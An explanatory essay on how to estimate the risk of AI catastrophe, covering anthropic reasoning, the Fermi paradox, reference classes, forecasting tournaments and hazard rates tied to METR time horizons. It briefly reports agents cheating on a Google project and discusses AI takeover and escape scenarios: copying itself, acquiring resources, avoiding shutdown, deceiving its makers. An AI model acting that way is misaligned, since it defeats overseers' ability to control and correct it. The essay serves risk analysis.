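The 50% in the bottom row is the anthropic shadow, because in either universe every biological mind alive after powerful AI has escaped a takeover. If AI minds count as observers, nine in ten observers in the dangerous universe are AIs. An observer is then ten times as likely to be biological in the safe universe, and the shadow disappears. If each AI-run planet held ten times as many minds as the others, both self-sampling figures would rise to 98% or 99%, while the self-indication figure would stay at 91%.

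Anyone who accepts the bottom row must therefore decide whether machines are conscious before judging how much a clean record shows about their danger. That seems wrong, because an AI could kill people just as effectively without having any experiences. This is another reason, besides Crisford's, to doubt the rule that produces the 50%.

### Being human as evidence about superintelligence

The people in the example had already lived through the arrival of powerful AI. Some philosophers think those who live before it can learn something from being human too. *The Universe Learning Itself* (2025) suggests that if civilizations often develop machine minds that outlast them, a randomly chosen observer in a large universe may well be artificial. We are not, and Pereira (2017), in *An Anthropic Argument against the Future Existence of Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence*, treats this as evidence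 that such minds will never be common. By superintelligence he means an AI that exceeds the cleverest human by at least as much as that human exceeds a mouse. His argument runs:

1. If anyone creates one superintelligence, many will follow.
2. If there are many, they will account for most of the conscious experience that ever exists.
3. We should expect our own experience to be fairly typical, so superintelligences probably do not account for most of it.
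4. Therefore, we will probably not create superintelligence.

The third premise needs a new rule because other animals vastly outnumber humans, which already makes us atypical. Pereira proposes that people should reason as if picked at random from all conscious experience, with larger minds counting for more. One human might then outweigh many mice, and one superintelligence many humans. He admits that nobody knows whether human minds are large enough to outweigh all the animals. If they aren't, humans are atypical even under his rule, and the third premise loses its support.

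The effect can be very large. Suppose superintelligence has a 50% chance of arriving and would have 99.9% of all experience if it did. Leaving animals aside, a randomly chosen experience has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being human if superintelligence arrives, and is certain to be human if it doesn't. Observing that our experience is human therefore shifts the odds to 1,000 to 1 against superintelligence arriving. Self-indication returns the odds to even, because a future with superintelligence contains 1,000 times as much experience and so starts with 1,000 times the weight.

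Pereira answers several objections, including the objection that nobody could have been anyone else, just as a sheep could not have been a cow. He replies with an example from the philosopher John Leslie, in which three people receive emeralds in one century and 5,000 people receive them in a later one. Recipients who don't know which century they are in should bet on the later one, since if they all do, 5,000 will win and only three will lose.

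But the emerald example differs from our situation in two ways. Leslie's later recipients are certain to exist, whereas superintelligence may never exist. His recipients also don't know which batch they are in, but we know that we live before superintelligence. If a coin toss decided whether the later emeralds would be handed out, and the first three recipients knew they were the first, they would win only half the time by betting that no later batch would follow. Betting therefore supports even odds in this case, as self-indication does.

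Another objection is that future computers might use their power to simulate human-level minds, which would keep minds like ours typical. Pereira thinks this unlikely, because a computer can't do more work in a simulation than it could do directly. He also rejects John Searle's argument that no digital computer could be conscious, and adds that even Searle would accept that a machine built like a brain could be conscious.

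The argument offers little reassurance, even to a reader who accepts all of it. Superintelligence might never come because it is too hard to build, but Pereira notes that we might also destroy ourselves first. And if superintelligent machines were unconscious, they could take over the world without making human experience any less typical.

### The empty sky

Pereira applies his conclusion to the whole universe, so astronomers can partly check it. If AI often replaced its makers elsewhere, some of those AIs should have spread between the stars and built things that people on Earth could see. A catastrophe on another planet would leave us alive to find the traces, unlike a fatal one in our own past.

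The economist Robin Hanson called whatever stops lifeless matter from developing into a civilization visible across space the "great filter". Garrett proposes that AI is the filter. With optimistic assumptions about how often life and intelligence arise, he estimates that the number of civilizations sending radio signals in our galaxy at any one time is about 0.01 times their average lifetime in years. If AI ends them after 100 to 200 years, there would be only one or two at a time, which would explain why nobody has heard from them.

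But killing its makers would not by itself make an AI silent. Nick Bostrom included AI in a list of possible filters in 2008, and according to the encyclopedia entry *Great Filter*, Katja Grace was apparently the first to notice this problem, in 2010. In *Beware future filters*, Hanson (2010) credited Grace and wrote that a powerful unfriendly AI can't be the filter because "we'd see the paperclips out there", referring to a standard thought experiment about an AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. Garrett himself says that machine civilizations would be especially well suited to spreading through the galaxy, so his explanation works only if the AIs usually die along with their makers or stay at home.

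*UFAI cannot be the Great Filter*, an essay on LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss AI risk, argues that the more confident someone is that most civilizations perish at about our stage, the less they should blame AI, since so many AI takeovers would have left visible traces. On this argument, someone convinced that AI is the main danger should conclude instead that civilizations like ours are rare.

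The size of the effect depends on how common such civilizations are. In the table below, the prior probability that AI usually replaces its makers and spreads visibly is 50%. If it doesn't, the probability that something else keeps every civilization from spreading is also 50%.

| Chance beforehand that civilizations like ours are common | Chance that AI usually replaces its makers, given an empty sky |
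|---|---|
| 10% | 49% |
| 50% | 40% |
| 90% | 15% |

If we are probably alone, the empty sky is hardly any evidence about AI, because it would be empty however dangerous AI was. AI looks much safer in the bottom row, but the hypothesis that something else stops everyone now has 69% of the probability there. That something might only be the difficulty of star travel, or it might be engineered disease or nuclear war, which Hanson listed among the remaining candidates. Grace argues in *Anthropic principles agree on bigger future* that self-indication raises the chance of a large filter ahead of us, and that self-sampling does too, depending on whom one counts. On that view, the total danger goes up, but AI makes up a smaller share of it.

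Readers of the LessWrong essay objected that AIs might spread at almost the speed of light. At 99.9% of that speed, machines crossing the galaxy's 100,000 light-years would arrive only about 100 years after the light from their departure, so hardly any civilizations would see them before they arrived. Others replied that most civilizations that see an empty sky would then have arisen early, before the machines filled the galaxy. Ours arose late, in a galaxy with billions of stars much older than the Sun.

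Perhaps AIs do not spread, or spread in ways that are hard to notice. Martin Rees and Mario Livio suggested in 2024 that AI might have no urge to expand. *Rare AI and the Fermi Paradox* replies that an AI aggressive enough to kill its makers would be unlikely to stay put. *The Fermi Paradox Implies Domination* notes that the AI would have to choose both to wipe out its makers and to contain itself. In *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, Ivliev (2026) expects machine civilizations to send out small probes instead of building structures around stars. A 10-kilogram probe at 1% of light speed could cross the galaxy in about 10 million years, roughly a thousandth of the galaxy's age. Telescopes could easily miss such probes, although Ivliev thinks we should have found traces nearby if any old civilization had sent them.

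The essay *Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse* treats the lack of visible AI disasters elsewhere as a reason for calm, but concedes that we may be unlike anyone else. A disaster on one planet might also be invisible from others. For example, an AI could kill everyone on Earth and break down a year later without causing any change that astronomers elsewhere could see.

### Lucky delays

A few people think survival has already begun to shape the history of AI. Karlin (2025), in *Anthropic Shadow Geopolitics*, reasons that futures full of observers contain most of the experience there will ever be, including memories and simulations of our own time, so we are probably in a history that leads to such a future. If powerful AI is close and very dangerous, he expects something short of extinction to delay it, such as a terrorist attack with an engineered disease or a war over Taiwan, where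 factories make most of the advanced chips. He guesses that a conventional war would delay AI by about five years and a nuclear war by several decades. He also wonders whether the anthropic shadow explains why the chip industry is concentrated in such a vulnerable place.

Karlin says the theory may be false. It also relies on assumptions similar to those in Pereira's argument, yet Pereira concludes that, because we are human, a future full of superintelligent minds is unlikely. A commenter on Karlin's essay calculated that the delay would have to last about 1,000 years for later observers to outnumber earlier ones by enough, so a five-year delay would be useless.

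The basic mistake is to treat future survival as something people have already observed. Everyone who survives a round of Russian roulette finds that the chamber was empty. But if five of the six chambers are loaded, someone about to pull the trigger has only a one in six chance of surviving, and no reason to expect the gun to jam.

Other people suggest that selection has already shaped the past. In their view, we were bound to find a history in which the first powerful systems were chatbots with no goals of their own, because more goal-driven machines would have killed everyone. If so, a lucky delay or a lucky choice of design might seem to be a sign of how dangerous AI is.

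Suppose a delay was 20% likely whether or not AI was dangerous, and that dangerous AI would have killed everyone without one. If AI was dangerous, people had a 20% chance of surviving and finding a delay in their past, because they survived only if the delay came. If AI was harmless, they were certain to survive, and their chance of finding a delay was also 20%. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the delay is not evidence of danger. Surviving without a delay would have proved that this kind of AI was harmless.

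## Which class of things AI should be compared with

Even if survival is ordinary evidence, people still have to decide which cases of survival are evidence about AI. A reference class is a group of past cases used to estimate the chance of an outcome in a new case. AI belongs to many reference classes, and their records are very different. It is a technology and a commercial product, it could be a weapon, and it may become a new kind of mind.

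The nineteenth-century logician John Venn illustrated the difficulty with made-up figures. Suppose that living in Madeira harms nine out of ten Englishmen but helps nine out of ten people with tuberculosis. A doctor has to decide whether to send John Smith, an Englishman with tuberculosis, to Madeira. The doctor would put his chance of harm at 90% based on other Englishmen, but at 10% based on other tuberculosis patients.

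The obvious remedy is to look up Englishmen with tuberculosis. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended roughly this, using the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics. But Smith also has an age, an occupation and a family history, and each detail added to the class leaves fewer cases. If the doctor includes everything about him, Smith is the only member of the class and there are no past cases to consult.

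In *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007), Alan Hájek argued that the reference class problem affects all the main accounts of probability, although philosophers had often treated it as a problem only for those that define probability as a frequency. Someone who treats probabilities as degrees of belief can assign almost any probability to an AI catastrophe without contradicting themselves. But if they want that probability to fit the historical record, they must choose which record to use, and there is no neutral rule for choosing. Hájek concluded that probabilities are always relative to some condition, so on his view "the chance of an AI catastrophe" is incomplete until somebody adds "given that AI is a technology" or "given that AI is more capable than people".

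People who make many predictions at once can partly solve the problem of choosing a comparison class. An insurer with a million customers, for example, can test which ways of grouping them best predict their claims. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025) argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem for such an insurer but can't solve it for an individual case. The first AI that outdoes people at everything will be a single case, if it arrives at all, so nobody can test beforehand which comparison class best predicts its effects.

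### AI as a tool

Narayanan and Kapoor have made the most developed case for comparing AI with ordinary technologies. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they liken AI to electricity and the internet, and criticize both optimists and pessimists for treating it as something like a separate species.

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) bases its argument on how technologies come to have effects, not on a count of harmless inventions. It argues that after researchers invent a method, companies have to turn it into products, users have to learn the products, and organizations and laws have to change. On this account, AI does good or harm when people put it to use, so people have a chance to intervene at each of these steps. The guide says it isn't sorting technologies into normal and abnormal ones and then calling AI normal.

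Several of these steps are slow even when the technology works. American air traffic control still depends on equipment designed in the middle of the twentieth century, although the harm from the delay is obvious. Nearly a year after the release of the first AI models that reason at length before answering, hardly any ChatGPT users had tried one.

Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish an AI's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change the world around it. Many of the limits on a system's power, such as the lack of a laboratory or a bank's approval, lie outside it, so it could not remove them just by becoming cleverer, even if it improved its own design. This is the strongest part of their case because it does not require AI progress to stop. They tell readers not to find their view more convincing when a new model disappoints, or less convincing when one impresses.

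Narayanan and Kapoor regard controlling AI as an engineering problem. In their view, developers don't have to give an AI perfect values if they can restrict its permissions, monitor it and build in fail-safes, and doing so needs no scientific breakthrough. If that is right, the best evidence about AI comes from power grids, aircraft and factory machinery, dangerous technologies that people have learned to manage.

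That record applies to AI only if people manage AI in the same way. Narayanan and Kapoor write that the limits on AI's power "are (and should be)" external, and that their view is as much a prescription as a prediction. A company that gives an agent a bank account and lets it act freely removes some of those limits. They also decline to predict what will happen after the period they describe, just as someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution could not have predicted computers. So they don't offer the comparison with electricity as a guide to all future AI.

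### The argument from ignorance

Some people who treat the survival record as evidence go further and argue that when we don't know which narrow class AI belongs to, we should compare it with the broadest one. Nobody has yet built an AI that outdoes people at everything, so nobody can test which narrow class it would belong to. They argue that we know only that it would be a technology, and that technologies as a whole have done far more good than harm. In a more modest version of the argument, "technology is good" is a default that evidence can override, as "lying is wrong" is for most people.

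A broad class reduces one kind of error, because one different outcome would greatly change an estimate based on three cases but hardly affect one based on 5,000. But extra cases don't help if they differ from the case being forecast in ways that affect the outcome. A doctor can't improve a forecast for John Smith, who has tuberculosis, by ignoring the disease and counting the whole population of England.

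One example that supporters of the broad class have used actually supports a narrower one. A patient will certainly die without a bone marrow transplant, but the transplant kills 66% of those who have it. The patient should accept it, even though they can't know whether they will survive. But the 66% figure comes from people who had the same operation. The death rate across all medical treatments, including aspirin, would have been much lower and of no use to the patient.

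Being unsure which class AI belongs to can lead to a much higher risk estimate than being sure it belongs to the broadest one, technologies in general. Suppose someone thinks there is a 95% chance that AI is like other technologies, with a 0.02% risk of catastrophe, and a 5% chance that it belongs to a class with a 50% risk. The overall risk is then about 2.5%, more than 100 times the figure for technologies in general.

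The average benefit of past technologies is also weak evidence about the risk of rare disasters. Someone can expect AI to be the best technology ever invented and still think it has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe.

### AI as a new kind of agent

Critics of the broad class say it rests on a "bucket error", the mistake of reasoning about several different things as if they were one. A plow, a computer virus and a glucose monitor have little in common except that people used knowledge to make them. Those who praise technology's record also tend to leave out nerve gas and nuclear bombs, which are technologies too. The critics accept that AI is a technology, but they think people could just as accurately call it a weapon or, if it becomes capable enough, an alien mind.

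If AI is a new kind of mind, the relevant history is what happened when more capable groups met less capable ones. When *Homo sapiens* spread beyond Africa, at least four other kinds of human, including the Neanderthals and the Denisovans, were living in Europe, Asia and the nearby islands. All of them disappeared within a few tens of thousands of years.

Researchers still disagree about why the other human species died out. Those species lived in small populations and went through sharp changes in climate. Bostrom suspects that modern humans' superior technology played a part, but it may have been only one cause among several. The other species also interbred with modern humans, so many people alive today carry some of their DNA. The precedent is worrying even if modern humans massacred no one, because the Neanderthals could also have died out by losing the best hunting grounds to them over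 many generations.

Meetings between human societies ended in more varied ways. The native peoples of the Americas and Australia survived the European invasions but lost most of their land and most of their power to decide their own future. In the Americas, disease killed far more of them than weapons did. Japan met better-armed outsiders in the nineteenth century, but it adopted their technology and stayed independent.

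Narayanan and Kapoor's view of human ability suggests that people could keep up with AI by using it, as Japan did with new guns. They think human intelligence is special because people have mastered their tools, which now include AI, so better AI also makes people more capable. But Japan's guns had no aims of their own, and AI systems might, so people would need to be able to trust the systems they relied on.

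Dominant species also leave many others alone. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) records a long argument between forecasters who were worried about AI and others who were not. One of the skeptics asked who would bother to hunt down every last cockroach. A worried forecaster replied in effect that a species can be wiped out without anyone hating it. People have reshaped most of the planet's land for their own purposes, and an AI might do the same for its own. Cockroaches have done well in a world run by people, but many large mammals died out after people arrived, so one species' greater ability does not alone determine what happens to the others.

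### Whether intelligence caused the extinctions

In a 2023 essay for the magazine Noema, the AI researchers Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues object to comparing AI with a more intelligent species that wipes out less intelligent ones. They say that superior intelligence is not the main reason one species wipes out another, and that humans are the only example they know of a species doing this to less intelligent ones. They offer a counterexample from the Late Devonian period, over 350 million years ago, when plants spread and diversified so quickly that they changed the atmosphere. This may have helped cause a mass extinction that killed three-quarters of all species, many of them probably more intelligent than plants.

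This refutes the idea that cleverer species naturally eliminate duller ones, but it gives little reason to worry less about AI. The plants had no goals or hostility, yet they may have helped kill most other species as a side effect of growing. If they are included in the record, they count as another case of a successful newcomer making the world unlivable for others.

Richards and colleagues have a better argument, based on AI's dependence on people. They say that one species drives another extinct by competing for resources, hunting it, or changing the environment, and that AI currently does none of these. They also argue that a superintelligent AI would want to preserve people because they supply its electricity and chips, just as people have reason to preserve the plants that make their oxygen. This dependence is a real difference from the earlier cases, since modern humans did not rely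 on Neanderthals for food.

This protection lasts only as long as AI depends on people. Richards and colleagues accept that if machines ran the mines, ships, power stations and chip factories, along with everything that connects them, a superintelligent AI might decide that people were a waste of resources. They expect full automation to take a long time and to give people many opportunities to step in. But companies have ordinary commercial reasons to automate each of these industries, and full automation could result without any of them intending it. Dependence also does not guarantee good treatment. People depend on cattle, which are in no danger of extinction but have no say in how they live.

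### Four classes side by side

Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough estimate for any class. When some of the earlier cases ended badly, the chance that the next one does is:

(bad outcomes + 1) / (cases + 2)

In the first three rows below, a bad outcome means the death of at least a tenth of humanity. In the last row, it means the disappearance of the less capable group, since no newcomer has yet displaced all of humanity.

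| Class | Cases counted | Bad outcomes | Naive estimate for AI | Main defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All technologies | 5,000 major ones (the round figure used earlier) | 0 | 0.02% | Nearly all were incapable of causing a catastrophe |
| Weapons of mass destruction | 3: nuclear, biological and chemical | 0 | 20% | There are very few cases, and all three weapons still exist |
| New pathogens | 4: the Black Death, 1918 influenza, HIV and Covid-19 | 1 | 33% | The list leaves out new diseases that never spread far |
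| Newly dominant species or societies | 4 other kinds of human | 4 | 83% | The same newcomer was involved each time, and the causes are in dispute |

The highest estimate is more than 4,000 times the lowest, and small changes in how cases are counted change most of the estimates substantially. If the third row also included 300 new diseases that died out before spreading widely, its estimate would fall from 33% to 0.7%. If all four disappearances in the last row had one cause, they would count as a single case, and the estimate would fall from 83% to 67%. Adding two societies that stayed independent, such as Japan and Siam, to the original four cases would lower the 83% to 63%.

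Comparing AI with weapons may make AI look safer than it is. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan point out that limiting the spread of nuclear weapons has taken a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, even though enriched uranium is hard to get. AI has no equivalent bottleneck, so they conclude that trying to keep it out of the wrong hands is a poor strategy. This also means that the world's success in limiting nuclear weapons is weak evidence that it could limit dangerous AI.

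The rows also overlap. The epidemics that followed Columbus could go in either of the last two, since disease caused most of the deaths and invaders took the land.

### Goals, supervision and copying

One way to choose a class is to ask which features caused the bad outcomes and whether AI has them. A jet engine has no goals, stops when the pilot shuts it down and can't make another jet engine. A virus has no goals either, but it copies itself and spreads without supervision, which is enough to kill millions. *Homo sapiens* pursued goals, acted without supervision, multiplied and was more capable than its rivals in important ways. AI could have some of these features but not others.

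The most obvious progress toward AI that works without supervision has come from recent agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. In May 2026 Google announced that a few dozen agents, working together, had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, the leading advocates of the tool view, found several faults in the announcement. The prompt was thousands of lines long, Google did not say clearly what counted as human help, and students often write simple operating systems, so the agents might have copied one. But they accepted that there was growing evidence that agents can do certain kinds of tasks for very long periods with little or no help. This does not refute the tool view, because people chose the task and could have stopped the agents at any time.

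The same project offers a little evidence about AI goals. In an earlier run the agents appeared to cheat, so Google's engineers added safeguards, including another agent to catch cheating, and started again. Systems that cheat are pursuing a target by means their makers did not want. But a chess program also pursues victory, and few people think it wants anything once the game is over. To resemble a rival species, an AI would need aims that outlasted its assigned task and conflicted with what people wanted, and cheating on a programming project doesn't show that it has such aims.

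Software is easy to copy, and thousands of people can download the same open-weight model. So far, though, mostly people decide where the copies go. AI would be much more like a pathogen if it could copy itself onto new computers, find the money to pay for them and avoid being switched off. The 2026 International AI Safety Report judges that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control, which suggests that they can't yet do all this reliably.

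These features suggest that today's agents are tools with some unusual properties, though they don't settle which class AI should be compared with. They also show which changes would make a species or a pathogen a better comparison.

### How forecasters used base rates

A base rate is how often something has happened in a chosen class. Studies by the Forecasting Research Institute show that skilled people who start from different base rates can reach very different forecasts. In 2022 the institute held a tournament for specialists in various dangers and for "superforecasters", generalists with excellent records on short-range questions. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI. Four months of discussion, with rewards for persuasive arguments, hardly changed either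 group's views. According to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among experts and 0.38% among superforecasters.

Individual answers varied enormously around these medians. The middle 90% of the answers from both groups, excluding seven people who answered exactly zero, ran from about one in a million to 37%. The choice of experts may also have affected the results, since 42% of the specialists had been to a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

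In the spring of 2023 the institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 skeptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. Rosenberg and colleagues report that the participants spent eight weeks reading, arguing and forecasting the probability that AI would cause extinction or an almost permanent collapse of civilization by 2100. The skeptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%.

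The gap came partly from the groups' different starting points, and probably not mainly from misunderstanding, since they could summarize each other's arguments well. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and some cited past scares such as the Year 2000 problem. The worried group started from the arrival of more intelligent species, especially humans, and the extinctions that followed. One of its members said that because different classes suggest different priors, people should doubt any very confident starting point.

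The groups also disagreed about which outcome needs a long explanation. Skeptics tended to list the steps that would have to go wrong before everyone died. With five steps that each have a 25% chance of happening, the total risk is 0.1%. Worried participants tended to list what would have to go right. If survival depends on three things that each have a 93% chance of going right, the risk is 20%. These step probabilities are invented and none looks extreme, but the resulting totals are close to the two groups' final medians. Both calculations assume that the steps are independent. A system that had already deceived its makers would probably find the later steps easier, so multiplying the skeptics' probabilities could understate the risk.

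Six of the worried participants lowered their forecasts during the project. One of them cited a better understanding of the historical base rate at which other species died out after humans appeared. Three cited growing political attention to AI, which is evidence about mitigation, not about which class of things AI should be compared with.

Much of the disagreement was about timing. The skeptics gave a median 90% chance that AI would surpass people in more than 95% of economically important fields by 2100, and the worried group gave 88%. The groups differed far more on when AI would have at least as much power over humans as humans now have over other species. The worried group's median answer was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450. The skeptics gave a 30% chance to a set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, including extinction and the loss of half the population, and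 the worried group gave 40%. Many skeptics therefore seem to have accepted that the comparison with a dominant species could eventually apply. They used the record of slow change mainly to argue that it would not apply this century.

Participants forecast whether, by the end of 2030, evaluators would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown outside the laboratory. The median skeptic gave this a 1% chance and the median worried participant 25%. Such a finding would raise the skeptics' median estimate of existential catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. Without it, the worried group's median estimate would fall only from 25% to about 23%. This was among the best questions anyone found for bringing the groups together, but learning the answer would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of opponents.

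Later results have not shown which group chose the better base rates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts from the 2022 tournament were about equally accurate on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Longterm Wiki reports that for AI advances that did occur, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% and experts 24.6%. But counting only events that happened favors whoever gives higher probabilities, since a forecaster who answered 100% to everything would get a perfect score.

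In a survey that ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026, the institute asked about two kinds of future. In one, AI progresses slowly and by 2030 is still only a capable assistant to human workers. In the other, it progresses rapidly and by then can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's population within five years:

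| Catastrophe by | If AI progresses slowly | If AI progresses rapidly |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These figures can't show whether opinion has changed since 2023, because both the people and the definition of catastrophe were different. But they show how much the experts think AI's abilities matter. The slow future is close to the tool view, and in the rapid future AI has at least the abilities that the agent view requires. The estimates for 2050 and 2100 are five times as high in the rapid future as in the slow one, a far smaller difference than the 4,000-fold range in the table of naive estimates. Even in the slow future, the experts' 2% is 100 times the figure for technologies in general.

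### Averaging over classes

Someone who can't choose a class may decide to average their estimates. If exactly one class is the right guide, the correct method is to weight each class's estimate by the probability that the class is the right one, then add the results. With equal weights, the four naive estimates give 34%. If "all technologies" gets 97% of the weight and the other three classes get 1% each, the result is 1.4%. Nearly all of that 1.4% comes from the three classes considered unlikely, so the answer depends mostly on the weights that are hardest to justify.

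Even with equal weights, the average depends on how someone divides up the list. Replacing "all technologies" with three separate classes for electricity, transport and computing, each with the same 0.02% estimate, would lower the average from 34% to 23%. Someone worried about AI could raise it again by listing Neanderthals and Denisovans separately.

The combined estimate also depends on the method of averaging. Rosenberg and colleagues combined two people's differing forecasts by taking the geometric mean of the odds, which is the square root of their product. For forecasts of 15% and 31.5%, this gives 22%, close to the ordinary average of 23%. For the four classes, whose estimates are much further apart, it gives 10%, compared with an ordinary average of 34%.

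Averaging can also fail because AI may belong to several classes at once. John Smith's doctor could average the 90% and the 10% and tell him that he has a 50% chance of harm. But if Englishmen with tuberculosis are a small part of both groups, Madeira could harm all or none of them with little effect on either record. Similarly, an average of the existing records would not show whether a technology that is also a more capable agent is much safer than past newcomers because people designed it, or more dangerous because people gave it access to everything they run.

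*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from the Georgetown University research center CSET, recommends methods that keep this kind of ignorance visible. It describes a six-sided die with a star on one side, no star on two others, and three sides you can't see. The chance of rolling a star is between one in six and four in six, and giving both figures is more informative than choosing one in between. For AI, giving a range of 0.02% to 83% would be more honest than giving 34%, but a government deciding how much to spend on AI safety would still have to judge how seriously to take each class.

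## A clean AI record when danger grows with capability

Someone who can't decide which class AI belongs to may prefer to look at AI alone. The second survival argument does this by relying on AI's own years of safe use. It still depends on a comparison, because it uses past AI systems, rather than jet engines or Neanderthals, as a guide to the AI systems of the next few years.

### The chicken and the turkey

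Tabarrok's turkey, which trusted the farmer most on the day before Thanksgiving, is a later version of an example from Bertrand Russell. In *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912), Russell described a man who feeds a chicken every day of its life and then wrings its neck. Russell wrote that the chicken would have benefited from "more refined views as to the uniformity of nature".

Russell still thought experience could support a conclusion. In the chapter *On Induction* he argued that a probability is always relative to certain data. Someone who has seen a great many white swans can soundly conclude that all swans are probably white, and finding a black one doesn't show that the reasoning was bad. But a person who also knew how much color varies within many animal species would be less confident in that conclusion. By this standard the chicken reasoned acceptably from what it had seen, but it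 went wrong because it knew nothing else.

Russell also explained that a more refined view would replace rules that have exceptions with rules that have none, as scientists try to do. Balloons are an exception to "unsupported bodies fall", but the laws of motion and gravitation cover both balloons and stones. Similarly, "the man brings food" is false on the day he kills the chicken, but "the man does what makes the farm pay" could be true every day.

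*The Fourth Quadrant* (Taleb 2008) describes a turkey whose "statistical department" grows more confident of human kindness with each of 1,000 daily feedings. Taleb was writing during the financial crisis, and the turkey stood for bankers. A friend of his had bought a package of subprime loans because thirty years of history supposedly showed that the trade was safe.

The turkey counted the safe days correctly but wrongly assumed that the risk was the same each day. The chance of slaughter was close to zero while the bird was small and close to 100% once it was fat, so every meal increased the danger. Taleb calls the general difficulty an inverse problem. Many different processes could have produced the same observations, and each implies a different forecast.

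People sometimes read too much into the turkey story. Russell and Taleb chose it for its ending, much as LeCun chose coffee and the printing press for theirs. If the farmer also feeds a dog every day for 1,000 days, the dog is right to expect breakfast on the next one. The 1,000 meals are equally probable for a dog and a turkey, so the likelihood ratio is 1, and only some knowledge of farming could show which animal is in danger. Anyone who cites the turkey against a clean AI record still has to argue that AI's danger is changing.

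### Survival under a changing danger

The survival formula (1 − *h*)ⁿ assumes the same hazard rate in every period. When the rate changes, each period needs one of its own:

chance of survival = (1 − *h*₁) × (1 − *h*₂) × … × (1 − *h*ₙ)

When the hazard in each period is small, the probability of surviving every period is close to 1 minus the sum of the hazards. A long clean record is therefore weak evidence if most of its periods carried almost no danger.

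Suppose an imaginary AI program has run safely for ten years. It might be harmless, or it might be dangerous in one of these ways:

| Danger | Chance of ten safe years | Likelihood ratio in favor of "harmless" | Chance of a catastrophe in the next five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, at 1% a year | 90% | 1.11 | 5% |
| Doubling every year, and 1% in the tenth year | 98% | 1.02 | 51% |
| None until the end of year 12, then 30% a year | 100% | 1 | 66% |

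AI's clean record is slight evidence against a constant danger, very slight evidence against a danger that rises with capability, and no evidence against a danger that begins at a capability threshold not yet reached. Unfortunately, the evidence is weakest against the dangers people would most want to rule out.

A clean record can even raise the estimated danger of the near future. Someone who gives each row of the table a probability of 25%, and the harmless hypothesis the remaining 25%, would put the danger of the next five years at 30.3% before taking the ten safe years into account and at 30.8% afterwards. The safe years slightly raise the probability of the harmless hypothesis, but they also raise the probability of the two hypotheses on which the worst years are still to come.

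Defenders of the survival record can point out that, though nearly worthless in year 10, it could be quite useful in year 15. Five more safe years would favor "harmless" over the doubling danger by two to one, and over the threshold by almost three to one.

The 2026 International AI Safety Report judged loss of control to be beyond current systems, so for that risk AI may now be in the position of the last row. If so, all systems to date have been below the threshold, and their good behavior is no evidence about systems above it. The weakness of current AI explains its clean record, so the two count as one reason for calm.

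### How much exposure there has been

METR, an organization that tests AI systems, publishes a widely used measure of how fast they are improving. It pays skilled specialists to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, records how long they take, and then has AI agents attempt the same tasks. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human time, at which METR expects the agent to succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this measures how difficult a task the agent can do, not how long it can work alone.

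Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported for METR in November that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The figure makes it possible to put numbers on the idea that danger grows with capability. Assume that the danger at any moment is proportional to the horizon of the best models. Going back in time, the danger then halves every 3.6 months, so all the danger of the past adds up to a finite amount:

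past exposure = 3.6 ÷ ln 2 ≈ 5.2 months at today's level

Here ln 2 is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.693. On this assumption, the whole history of AI has tested humanity about as severely as five months with today's models would. Nine-tenths of that exposure came in the past twelve months, so "people have used AI for years" greatly overstates the length of the record. If the doubling continues, the exposure in the next year will be:

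5.2 × (2^(12/3.6) − 1) ≈ 47 months at today's level

That is nine times as much as in the whole of the past.

A forecast also needs a prior. Treat one month at today's level as one draw from an urn, so that there have been about 5 safe draws and the next year will bring about 47 more. The table applies Laplace's prior and Haldane's, which gives even odds of no danger at all, to two doubling times, the recent 3.6 months and the seven months that METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives for the period from 2019 to 2025:

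| Doubling time | Past exposure, in months at today's level | Next year's exposure | Chance of catastrophe next year (Laplace) | Chance of catastrophe next year (Haldane) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 5.2 | 47 | 88% | 12% |
| 7 months | 10 | 23 | 67% | 6% |

None of these percentages is a prediction. Laplace's prior starts with even odds that today's AI has more than a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe each month, and hardly anyone believes that. Haldane's figures depend, as before, on what counts as one draw. If a draw were a day at today's level of capability instead of a month, the 12% would fall to 0.6%.

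The record sets only a very loose upper bound on the danger. At the usual 95% standard, five months of exposure can rule out only a danger above 44% a month at today's level. With the seven-month doubling time, the bound is 26%. Taleb's rule of thumb leads to a similar conclusion. Estimating how often something happens takes about three times as many days of data as the typical gap between events, even on the generous assumption that the past is representative. By that rule, five months of data are enough to estimate the frequency of disasters only if they happen at least every seven or eight weeks.

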